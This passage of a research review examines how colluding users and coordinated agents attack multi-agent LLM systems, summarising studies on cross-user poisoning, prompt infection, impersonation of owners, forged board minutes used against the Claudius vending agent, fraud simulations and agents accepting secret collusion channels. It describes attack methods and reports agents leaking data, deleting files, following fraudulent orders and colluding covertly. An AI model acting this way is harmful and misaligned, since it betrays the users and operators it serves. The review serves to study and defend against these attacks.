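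Honest members can also protect cheats by being reluctant to punish them. In Rehm's main games, agents often proposed laws to remove members, but passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named a victim. Removal in those games was often a way to share scarce fish among fewer members, and agents may be more willing to expel a cheat. If they are no more willing, a coalition would need fewer allies than the pool's arithmetic implies.

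A coalition can poison shared information so that honest agents help it. Suppose three colluders want to expel an honest member who always pays. Their three bad ratings leave it with 6/9, which is safe. But if they also write in the pool's shared notes that the member faked its payments, and two honest agents believe them and rate it badly too, the score drops to 4/9, just as it would with five colluders, and the pool excludes it. Coordination helps here because an agent that checks one colluder's claim against another's will find that they match.

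Attackers can also hide commands in the information, a technique called prompt injection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four defences together cut the success rate of 14 such attacks on a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%. Those attacks don't require colluding users, and defences against hidden commands may do little about a false statement that several members of a coalition confirm.

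### Communication between agents

Agents need to exchange information to cooperate, but the same exchange can spread lies and hostile instructions. Two studies from 2024 seem to reach opposite conclusions. The first, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. The lake holds up to 100 tons, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month forever, but if they take much more, the stock eventually collapses. Each agent chooses its catch privately, then all the agents see the catches and discuss them.

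Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource early. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Without communication, agents using the four most successful models overused the resource by 22%. Adding a greedy newcomer to an established group of GPT-4o agents lowered the survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%, though in some runs the others persuaded it to take less.

The models in that study are now old, and cooperation in such games has improved. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, found that groups of four GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5-mini agents kept the resource alive in every run. But when the researchers gave one of the four a plan for greed, deceit or another uncooperative strategy, the GPT-5-mini groups survived only 20% of the time and the GPT-4.1-mini groups never did. Newer models aren't always more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning*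 (2025) reports that models built to reason at length contributed less in public goods games. In Rehm's study, the power to make laws raised survival without starvation from 52.5% to 75% when fish were plentiful. That gain could be due to chance once he corrected for the number of comparisons, and it disappeared when fish were scarce.

Later experiments also found that communication helps, though how much depends on who can read the messages. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), one-word messages raised cooperation among four models from 0% to 96.7% in a Stag Hunt. Nobody in that game gains by leaving a group that is already cooperating, so the agents only needed to coordinate. Cooperation is harder in the pool because agents are still tempted to cheat. In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, which has the same temptation, cooperation averaged 59% without messages,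 92% with public messages and 70% with only private messages. Gemini agents did worse with private messages than with none. These averages somewhat overstate cooperation, because any payment above zero counted as cooperating.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studies a self-copying attack that spreads through messages between agents. An outsider hides an instruction in a document, the first agent to read it obeys and passes it on, and later agents do the same. In chains of agents, the attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history than when each saw all of it. In a simulated town where agents met in pairs, one infected agent had infected all the others by about the fifth turn in a population of 10, and by about the sixth in a population of 20. This happened only when the instruction also tricked agents into rating it as an important memory;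 otherwise the infection died out.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Piatti and colleagues compared agents that could talk with agents that couldn't, whereas Lee and Tiwari varied how much history the agents shared and let them communicate in both conditions. The 22% and the 20% therefore measure different things and can't be compared. The agents also treat messages differently. In GovSim, they can weigh the proposals and complaints they receive, whereas an infection spreads when an agent treats another agent's message as an order. A designer can try to block such orders while still allowing proposals. Lee and Tiwari found that labelling each message with the agent that sent it barely helped alone, but stopped every attack they tried when combined with a method of marking text that came from agents.

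If three agents say that a fourth didn't pay, their messages look like ordinary talk, and no label shows whether they are warning the group or framing an innocent member. The pool can't filter out such messages because it needs warnings to catch cheats. It can check them against payment records that members can't edit, which is safer than asking another member.

Neither study involved colluding users. GovSim's agents had no users behind them, and Prompt Infection had one outside attacker. Colluding users can plan by phone or in a private chat, regardless of what the system allows their agents to say. If the pool's operator cut off communication between agents, honest agents could no longer agree on contributions or warn each other, but the coalition could keep coordinating much as before.

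## Several users against one shared agent

In the compute pool, colluding users have to get past the other members' agents. When several people share a single agent, colluding users only have to get past that one, and its job is to do what its users ask. Suppose ten colleagues share an office agent that handles their invoices, calendars and files, and one of them tells it to copy every invoice to an outside address. The request might have a legitimate accounting purpose, or it might be an attempt to steal the data.

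### Whose instruction applies to whose task

Many defences against prompt injection are designed to keep instructions separate from data. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the file, the agent should read it without obeying it. This separation doesn't help with the colleague's request, which comes from a real user through the proper channel. The agent has to decide whether one user's instruction should still apply when the agent is working for another user.

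The agent can't ignore all such instructions. A team leader who says that meetings must end by five wants the agent to apply the rule to everybody, and a shared agent that handled each user separately would be of little use to a team. To tell the two requests apart, the agent needs information about who may set rules for whom, but few offices write this down.

Language models get little training in serving several users at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that training examples normally present every instruction as coming from a single "user" role, and that developers usually reduce people's preferences to one score. The resulting model does not explicitly represent who is speaking, how to weigh one user's wishes against another's, or what each user may see. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, call much the same gap the lack of a "stakeholder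 model". The agents they tested tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. Colluding users can easily exploit all three tendencies by taking turns.

*Harness-MU* (2026) proposes fixing in advance which users may access each sensitive item, so that nothing said in the conversation can change it. This should stop an unauthorised colleague from persuading the agent to share a salary file. It would not stop an authorised user from passing the file to a colluding colleague.

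### Cross-user poisoning

*MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls attacks like the invoice request "cross-user poisoning". An adversarial user plants an instruction in the agent's shared history or memory, and the agent later follows it while working for another user.

In their formal version, some of the users are adversarial and the rest are benign. The adversarial users can send a limited number of messages and read the replies, but they can't edit or delete the history. They want the agent to carry out a harmful sequence of actions S, such as sending an email to a particular address. The attack succeeds if, at some turn t after it begins,

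- the agent's actions at turn t match S, and
- turn t serves a benign user.

Because of the second condition, an attacker who only makes the agent misbehave on his own task has not succeeded. An attack can succeed without the benign user noticing. In one of the paper's examples, the agent sends the attacker's email and then does exactly what the user asked for.

Patlan and colleagues first tried the attack on two real systems, using their own accounts on a private Discord server. Continua, an assistant for group chats, had a safeguard to stop instructions carrying over between users. After the researchers bypassed it, the agent put the attacker's link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS, a framework for agents that can handle cryptocurrency, used one memory for several platforms, so an instruction planted on Discord later caused the agent to redirect a transfer that someone requested on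 X. The transfer was on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no market value.

For a more systematic test, the researchers built three simulated settings: an airline's booking service, an office workspace and a Slack team. They combined 111 ordinary tasks with 14 attacks to make 495 cases. A language model played the benign users. Each user saw only the messages about their own task, while the agent saw the whole history. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the agent handled one attack and one ordinary task, with and without a filter that screens incoming messages.

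| Model running the agent | Attack success | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |

The smallest model was the safest, possibly because it was worse at following complicated instructions of any kind.

The attacks also kept working after the attacker stopped sending messages. When the researchers followed one attack with five ordinary tasks, the agent carried out the harmful action at least once in about 59% of Slack runs, 61% of airline runs and 86% of workspace runs. In most of the runs where the attack succeeded, the agent did so in four or all five tasks.

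Patlan and colleagues compared cross-user poisoning with ordinary prompt injection. In the Slack setting, hidden instructions worked on GPT-4.1 1.9% of the time, while cross-user poisoning worked 82% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 1% and 98%. They conclude that models have become better at resisting commands in documents but still can't keep users separate.

That is probably true, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The paper describes the poisoned messages as ordinary-looking, but those in the main tests posed as orders from an administrator and included forged conversation entries in which the agent had already agreed. The comparison therefore changes both the instruction's source and its disguise. Software that stopped users from forging entries might defeat many of these attacks, but that would not help the agent determine whether to obey a polite request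 to copy every invoice. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

The formal definition allows any number of adversarial users, so it could describe a coalition. However, each session in the reported experiments contains only one injected attack, so the success rates are evidence about a single adversarial user and do not show whether several attackers do better by coordinating.

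### Separating users by task

Patlan and colleagues also tested a defence. When a user first contacts the agent, a small language model decides whether the message belongs to an existing task or a new one. From then on, the agent sees only the history of that user's task group. With this defence, no attack succeeded in any of the three settings. The agent's success at ordinary tasks fell from 81.3% to 66.7% on Slack and from 46.7% to 44.1% in the airline setting, which they attribute to sorting errors that hid information users needed. In the workspace setting it rose from 72.0% to 75.1%.

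The defence doesn't protect members of a group from one another. Suppose twelve people work on four projects, three to a project, and the agent sorts them correctly. A lone attacker can affect only the two colleagues on the same project, but four attackers, one on each project, can affect all eight of the others.

This makes four attackers worse than one, but four people in the same positions who had never heard of each other could do the same damage. The added effect of coordination is the harm that k coordinated attackers do minus the harm that k independent attackers do. It is zero here, but it would be positive if the attackers helped one another get into projects where they didn't belong, for example if a real project member told the agent that an outsider had just joined the team.

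One person can also try to join several groups using Sybil identities. Patlan and colleagues recommend strong authentication and limits on how fast users can send messages, though they did not test either.

### One attacker or four

*SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination more directly. It uses 24 fictional group chats set in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. In each, a target agent can look up a confidential record containing five protected fields, such as a patient's name, date of birth and record number. The agent may use the record for its work, but its instructions forbid it to post any of the five fields in the chat. Attackers posing as colleagues try to make it post them.

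The experiment compares a single attacker with a group of four that can also plan in a private channel the target can't see, while an "overseer" chooses which of the four speaks next. The attackers and the overseer are all AI agents running GLM 5.2, so the experiment tests coordinated agents and has no human users. The target is also only partly like a shared agent, because it answers requests from everyone in the chat but has its own record and job.

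Each side could use 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) per run. For the four attackers, private planning and the overseer counted towards this limit. The researchers tried seven tactics, including urgency, offering information in exchange, and asking for protected details as part of a routine check. With 24 chats and seven tactics, each target model faced 168 attacks by a single attacker and 168 by a group of four.

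| Target model | Runs with any leak, one attacker | Runs with any leak, four attackers | Protected fields leaked, one attacker | Protected fields leaked, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

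The lone attacker did at least as well as the coordinated group against every target, and the choice of target mattered far more than the number of attackers. Nemotron and Qwen leaked to almost anyone, so their results reveal little about whether a group is more likely to cause a leak. The group had plenty of room to improve on the lone attacker against the other three targets, but it did no better against any of them and clearly worse against GPT-OSS.

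The result depended somewhat on the tactic. When the attackers presented the request as a routine handover of work, GPT-OSS leaked to a lone attacker in 62.5% of runs and to the group in 25%. When they made the protected details seem necessary for the task, it leaked to a lone attacker in 45.8% of runs and to the group in 50%. Each percentage comes from only 24 runs, so the second difference is a single run.

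Several features of the design probably worked against the group. The token budget counted the conversation history again each time a model reread it, so four attackers and an overseer may have run out of tokens after asking the target fewer questions. All four attackers also had to use the same tactic. The rules barred them from inventing emergencies or claiming authority their roles didn't give them, which limited what they could achieve by backing up one another's lies. Farajidizaji and colleagues cite an earlier case on Microsoft's internal platform in which one attacker obtained private information by using three identities that backed each other up.

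An equal budget makes sense for a company deciding how to spend a fixed sum on testing. It fits human colluders less well because each person brings their own time and account, so four employees who each spend an hour on the agent have four hours between them. Measuring the added effect of coordination would require comparing four coordinated attackers with four independent ones, giving every attacker the same budget. The researchers did not run that comparison, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of extra identities from that of private planning.

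Each run also ended at the first leak, so the lower share of fields leaked to groups means that the target revealed less in the first reply that leaked anything. A coalition that kept asking might have collected the rest later.

In the experiment, GLM 5.2 looked up protected data in 64.3% of its 168 runs against a lone attacker but posted any of it in only one. An operator who treated every lookup as a breach would have raised more than a hundred false alarms to catch one leak.

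### Twenty researchers and six agents

In Shapira and colleagues' study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents built with OpenClaw. The agents could use email, Discord and the command line of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner but also accepted messages from the other researchers, so in practice the agents were shared. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, its agents are not meant to be shared in this way, so the study shows what can happen when people ignore the guidance.

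Most of the attacks took only one person. A researcher got an agent to list 124 emails and then hand over the text of nine that had nothing to do with him by claiming to be short of time. Another agent refused to give him a Social Security number from an email, but revealed it when he asked for the whole email. In a different attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent noticed the change in a channel where it already knew the researcher, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and deleted its own memory files at the researcher's request.

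In one case, two people put pressure on an agent that had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of the six complained, then rejected each remedy the agent offered and demanded a bigger one, until it had deleted names from its memory and promised to leave the server. A second researcher then pointed out that the agent still seemed to know the first, although it had said that the record was gone, which gave the first researcher a new grievance to exploit. The owner ended the episode by telling the agent that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. The case shows how a second person can help an attacker, but it isn't evidence of collusion, because the published account mentions no plan between the two.

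In another case, a researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one complied while the other refused. When the agents later compared their day's work, the one that had refused warned that the same person was probing both of them, and the other said it would stop complying. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this policy in the second agent's memory. Two colluding researchers could have made one request each, which would have given the agents less of a pattern to notice.

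The study was designed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do, so we can't tell from it whether two attackers would have done better than one.

### A newsroom and a vending machine

In late 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let journalists at The Wall Street Journal deal freely with Claudius, an AI shopkeeper running on Anthropic's model Claude. Joanna Stern, who looked after the vending machine, describes the experiment in the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), also published by To Vima. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, with instructions to make a profit.

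With a handful of colleagues in the channel, Claudius kept to its rules. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Over more than 140 messages, a reporter named Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

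A second version, with a newer model and a supervising agent called Seymour Cash as its chief executive, resisted for a while. Long then produced a document and minutes from an invented board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

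Stern attributes each decisive act to a single named reporter, although her story reads like a revolt by the whole newsroom. She also writes that colleagues worked with Claudius in small groups and tried together to outsmart it, but she does not say which results came from those efforts. Even well-organised groups would not have been colluding in the sense used here, because Anthropic had invited the journalists to attack its agent and they hid nothing from the company.

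Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company's staff had been playing tricks on Claudius for months and were getting bored, so it turned to a newsroom as an adversarial setting that it didn't control. The company had already found Seymour to be a weak supervisor, which approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so a customer who could persuade one had a good chance of persuading the other. Anthropic and Andon Labs told the newspaper that Claudius may also have lost track of its goals as the conversation grew longer. Anthropic added that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's own customers use.

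A similar thing happened in Anthropic's own office during a vote on the supervisor's name. One employee, Mihir, had proposed "Big Dawg". Another claimed without evidence that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted the claim. The second employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. The staff running the project had to remove him.

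In both episodes, one person faked a group's support. The agent had no reliable way to check whether the directors had met or the voters had voted, so nobody needed to recruit real accomplices.

### Crowds and coalitions

People confused crowds with coalitions well before the current agents. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. But some of the offensive posts were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat, which one person could do alone.

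A crowd can defeat an agent without any coordination, simply by making many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

GLM 5.2 leaked in one of 168 runs against a lone attacker, which suggests p was about 0.6%, though one leak is weak evidence for any rate. If 70 people each made five such attempts, the chance of at least one leak would be about 88%. An operator who finds that one member of a large office has broken the agent should therefore not conclude that the office conspired. In a shared channel, others can also copy an attack that worked.

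Coordination helps attackers when an attack needs several people. Suppose the office agent will release the customer list only after two employees have separately approved it. Two employees who agree in advance can get the list, which neither could get alone, however often they asked. But if the agent is as trusting as Claudius, one employee can get it without an accomplice by claiming that a colleague has approved. Making the agent check approvals properly would prevent this, and would leave collusion as the most obvious way to get the list.

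## Colluding users who each direct an agent

Colluders who each have their own agent can instruct it to carry out their plan among agents that serve other people, so they do not need to fool a shared assistant. For example, three members of the compute pool might agree by phone to get a fourth expelled, then give their agents matching instructions.

### Hostile instructions in place of hostile users

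The main experiments on this kind of attack leave out the step in which users agree to collude. Researchers write a malicious aim into the instructions of several agents, run the system and measure the damage. For the honest agents, this is much the same as facing agents with hostile users, because either way they are dealing with a language model that follows hostile instructions. The experiments can therefore show what may happen once users have agreed on a plan, but they show much less about whether users would agree on one.

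Human colluders have to recruit partners, worry about betrayal and risk losing their jobs or accounts. An agent with a malicious prompt has none of these difficulties, so experiments that use such agents make collusion look easier than it is. But the agents in these experiments have to improvise, whereas human colluders can watch how the plan is going, talk again and give their agents new orders.

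Several of the studies also assume that one attacker controls all the malicious agents. That is lone misuse rather than user collusion, although the results may still apply to users who coordinate so closely that they act as one.

Only two of the main experiments come close to measuring the added effect of coordination, because the others have no comparison group with the same number of attackers who cannot coordinate.

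### Ten fraudsters on a social platform

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a social platform with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them AI agents. The researchers told the fraudsters that they belonged to a malicious group and should make as much money as possible. The fraudsters started with 140 fraudulent posts, drawn from a collection covering 28 kinds of scam. Like the other users, they could post, comment and send private messages. They could also recognise their accomplices' posts, and each could decide whether to work with the others. A typical scam began with a public post, moved to a private chat and ended with a request for money.

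The researchers then ran the simulation with and without a private channel in which the fraudsters could share information and plan together. Fraudsters run by the model DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 17% of the ordinary users without the channel and 41% with it. The share of private conversations with fraudsters that ended in a successful fraud rose from 35.0% to 60.2%.

The number of attackers and their aim stayed the same, so the extra 24 victims per hundred are a fairly direct estimate of the private channel's effect. Some of the gap may be due to chance. Ren and colleagues report results between 11% and 15% for another model, DeepSeek-V3, in what looks like the same set-up, but that variation is much smaller than 24 points.

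The comparison probably understates the effect of coordination, because fraudsters without the channel still knew they belonged to a group and could apparently still recognise and support each other's posts in public. Ten fraudsters unaware of one another might have done worse.

It is less clear how the channel helped. With DeepSeek-R1, 41% of the targets heard privately from two or more fraudsters, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3. Accomplices also commented on 15% of the fraudulent posts, compared with 9%. This suggests teamwork, but DeepSeek-R1's agents were also unusually active. They wrote 1,548 comments while GPT-4o's wrote 193, and each new comment helped keep a scam visible because the platform favoured recent activity. Comparing the models therefore can't show how much teamwork helped and how much persistence did.

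Most other models defrauded 6% of users or fewer even with the channel, so colluding is of little use to an agent that can't run a scam. The victims' ability matters too. Fraudsters running DeepSeek-V3 succeeded against 11% of users running Qwen-2.5-32B, but only 1% of users running DeepSeek-V3. Since the victims were language models playing ordinary people, these rates are poor predictors of how many people would pay. They are more relevant to delegated agents that can spend their users' money.

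A larger population lowered the fraud rate but didn't always reduce the number of victims. Ten fraudsters defrauded 12% of 100 users (about 12 people), 7.5% of 200 (about 15) and 1.4% of 500 (about 7). An operator who tracked only the percentage might think that growth from 100 to 200 users had made the platform safer, even though about three more people had lost money.

### Two liars in a group of five

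Groups of agents can also pool what they know to answer questions, and colluders can try to steer the answer. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. Two of them had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer.

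In the independent version, each attacker argued its case. In the cooperative version, each also received its ally's latest message and judged how persuasive it was. The attacker endorsed the message if it was strong and offered a new argument for the same answer if it was weak. The researchers used 400 questions from each of three test sets, covering general knowledge, common sense and logic. The table gives the share of questions that the groups answered correctly, averaged across the three sets. The last two columns show results with a defence called STAR.

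| Model running the agents | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers | Independent attackers, with STAR | Cooperating attackers, with STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5% | 17.9% | 62.3% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.1% | 16.9% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| All three | 35.7% | 30.3% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

Without the defence, cooperation between the attackers lowered the groups' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of that drop came from GPT-5-Nano. The effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo was about one point, perhaps because its groups had little accuracy left to lose. They answered less than 5% of the logic questions correctly even when the attackers worked independently.

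The effect looks modest partly because the "independent" attackers had already agreed on which wrong answer to argue for. Together they needed to persuade only one honest agent to get a majority of the five votes. If they had argued for different wrong answers, each would have needed to persuade two. The 5.3 points therefore measure what attackers who already share a goal gain by responding to each other's arguments. The gain over two attackers who had not agreed on an answer is probably larger.

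Luo and colleagues gave each attacker its own turns in the discussion, whereas SwarmLeak made four attackers share one attacker's budget. Separate turns are closer to how people collude, which may help explain why cooperation helped the attackers in their study but not in SwarmLeak. However, Luo and colleagues assume a single attacker who has taken over two agents by prompt injection, so their result fits one person with two agents at least as well as it fits two users.

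STAR uses a language model to label every sentence the agents write as true or false, with a confidence score. It adds up the scores of each agent's sentences that were labelled false, and treats an agent as suspicious if its total is above 0.3. STAR then inserts corrections into that agent's messages before the other agents read them, and leaves its answer out of the final vote. This process roughly doubles the number of tokens used per question.

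With STAR in place, cooperation between the attackers made little difference. This is probably because the checker judges each sentence on its merits, so a lie doesn't become more credible when another attacker repeats it. Honest agents may be more easily swayed by agreement than the checker is.

STAR caught more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but that figure does not show how many honest agents it wrongly flagged. The test also suits the defence unusually well, because a model that can identify the false sentences in a discussion may be able to answer the question without the discussion. In the compute pool, the checker might have to decide whether member four faked a payment, and general knowledge would not help with that.

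### Misleading with true statements

A sentence checker also has nothing to correct if every sentence is true. Suppose the colluders in the pool post three accurate notes: member four's agent was offline on Tuesday, somebody corrected the payment log on Wednesday, and member four got the best slot on Thursday. An honest agent might conclude that member four tampered with the log, even though nobody claimed this.

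In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of deception using tweets about six real news events, including the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings air crash. For each event, they chose false or unverified rumours and tried to make an AI analyst believe them by showing it only true tweets. Three agents prepared the material. A "writer" built a story from the tweets, an "editor" split it into pieces and put them in a suggestive order, and a "director" judged how convincing the result was and sent back criticism. Seemingly unrelated accounts then posted the pieces.

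The deception succeeded 74.4% of the time on average against eight proprietary models and 70.6% against six open-weight ones. Claude 3 Haiku accepted the false story most often, at 91.5%, and the newer Claude 4.5 Haiku least often, at 42.4%. A second layer of agents that reviewed the analysts' conclusions still accepted the false story more than 60% of the time, whether they took a majority vote among analysts or had one judge examine the analysts' reports alongside the raw evidence. Analysts who have read the same slanted feed aren't really independent, so their agreement is weak evidence.

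The researchers also removed parts of the attacking team to see how much each contributed. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full team succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% without the editor, 63.5% without the director's criticism, and 26.8% when a single agent did the whole job.

The team outperforms the single agent by about 50 points, a much bigger effect than those in the other two studies. This gap does not measure the added effect of coordination, because the team also gets several rounds of drafting and criticism, and some of its advantage may come from doing more work. The teamwork also takes place before anything is published, and one person could run the whole team and own all the accounts, as Hu and colleagues assume.

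The study is still relevant to colluding users because it describes an attack in which none of them has to lie. If the pool's operator confronted the three members, each could show that his note was accurate. To find the deception, the operator would have to read all three notes together and ask why these users had chosen these facts at this moment. The same check could cast suspicion on an innocent group that happened to notice the same things.

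### Leaders, numbers and plans that need everyone

Coalitions of people may have a ringleader, or their members may just copy whatever works. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, the earlier study by Ren and colleagues, compares the two. It simulates 1,000 users of an online platform, 100 of them malicious, mostly with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The malicious agents spread false news in one scenario, and in the other they promote dishonest sellers in an online shop with tactics such as fake reviews and inflated sales.

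Some of the malicious groups had a leader that followed the group's progress and assigned tasks. In the others, agents recognised posts that their accomplices had written or promoted, and chose for themselves whether to join in. The leaderless groups did more harm in both scenarios. Their false news attracted more likes and reposts, and their sellers made more sales and profit. The researchers think this is because agents under a leader all behaved in similar ways, whereas the others tried a wider range of tactics.

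If the same is true of people, a loose group of users who imitate one another could be more dangerous than a disciplined ring, and investigators would find no ringleader. But a leader's value depends on its orders, and a person could probably give better ones than a small language model from 2024. The comparison also can't show how much difference coordination made, because both kinds of group coordinated. Ren and colleagues write at one point that the leaderless agents acted independently, but those agents could still recognise and support one another.

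The researchers also varied the number of malicious agents from 1 to 100 while keeping the total amount of malicious activity the same. One very active agent reduced the spread of misinformation, possibly because its activity led the recommendation system to favour the few posts that agent preferred. The harm rose sharply with more than ten agents, and then each extra agent added less. Because total activity was constant, the rise can't be explained by more attackers doing more. But it may reflect the number of accounts, a hundred of which one person can open, rather than cooperation between them.

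Another test comes closer to measuring the added effect of coordination. The malicious agents normally shared notes with the group about which tactics had worked. When the researchers stopped them from reading each other's notes, the agents did less harm and adapted less well.

Some plans fail unless every colluder does a particular job. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of security tests for multi-agent systems, includes attacks of this kind. The systems tested had four agents with different jobs, in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. The researchers changed the instructions of two agents so that they would work together towards a harmful result, and counted the attack as successful only if both used a harmful tool that the researchers had supplied. They tried 50 cases for each combination of model and system design.

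In the main results, covering ten models and three system designs, most success rates were between 2% and 16%, with extremes of 0% and 34%. At least one of the two agents used its harmful tool much more often, in 10% to 48% of cases. (The two sets of figures don't fit together perfectly. For Llama-3.1-8B in one design, both agents supposedly acted in 34% of cases but at least one in only 20%, so the researchers must have judged the two outcomes differently or made an error.)

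A single saboteur in the same tests succeeded 20% to 70% of the time. The saboteur only had to give misleading output or spoil the task, so this doesn't mean that two colluders are less dangerous than one saboteur. Kavathekar and colleagues also didn't test two agents that had the same harmful aims but did not know about each other, so we can't tell from their figures what collusion added. Judging by those figures, though, a plan with two essential parts seems to break down often when agents carry it out alone. Two human colluders would have an advantage here, since one could ring the other to say that an agent hadn't done its part.

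### Labels, bans and shared warnings

Both platform simulations also tested ways to limit the damage. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* put warning labels on every malicious post halfway through the run. The false news then spread more slowly and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing. The malicious agents reacted by writing many more new posts and choosing their words more carefully. No real platform could label every malicious post correctly, so these results are a best case.

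Labels helped less against fraud. In the later simulation, they lowered the share of users defrauded from 15% to 10% when DeepSeek-V3 ran the fraudsters, and from 10% to 8% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. With labels, DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters succeeded in slightly more of their private conversations, 50.0% compared with 45.8%. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the fraudsters adapted to the warnings. But with only about ten victims, a 50% success rate implies roughly twenty conversations, so one or two different outcomes would erase the rise.

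Banning worked better. A monitoring agent read each user's public posts and comments, estimated the risk that the user was a fraudster, and removed anyone above a threshold. It caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters run by DeepSeek-V3 without removing any honest users, and the share of users defrauded fell from 15% to 3%. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, a similar detector's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3% over time as the remaining malicious agents learned to imitate ordinary users.

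Honest users could also protect one another. When the researchers encouraged all the honest agents in the fraud simulation to post warnings and share what they had learned, DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters succeeded against 2% of users. Encouraging only half of the honest agents worked nearly as well. The result is promising, but the researchers had not told the fraudsters to post false warnings, as colluding users might.

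### Whether agents go along

All these attacks depend on agents doing what the colluders want, and an agent could in principle refuse its own user. In the fraud simulation, however, most models followed openly fraudulent instructions. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but the next most reluctant model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 0.3% of the time. The colluding agents in TAMAS rarely refused either. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more reluctant.

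An agent's attitude to collusion also matters when its user has not asked it to collude, because it may do so if given the opportunity. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested this in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, using two four-player games. One was a bluffing card game, and in the other, players collected apples while keeping a shared river clean. They offered an agent either a secret channel for talking to one other player or secret strategic advice for the two of them, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Neither agent was penalised for refusing.

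Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted at least 98% of the offers, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused them all. The researchers then changed the tool's description but not what it did. The table shows how often several models accepted the secret channel.

| Model | Described as secret and unfair | Described neutrally | Description raises ethical concerns |
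|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% |

When the channel was described neutrally, both models that had refused it accepted it at least some of the time, and four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same sensitivity to wording. The neutral description still made clear that the channel was private and exclusive, so an agent could have worked out that the other players would be at a disadvantage. Claude and Qwen accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools, described just as neutrally, only 0% to 37% of the time, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

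Refusing the unfair offer did not necessarily reflect a concern for fairness either. Qwen always accepted tools offered openly to every player, but Claude refused those too. Some other models seemed to accept the unfair offer because they had been instructed to win. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the secret channel. Delegated agents often have similar instructions, such as getting the best deal for their users, so the original version of the test may be more realistic.

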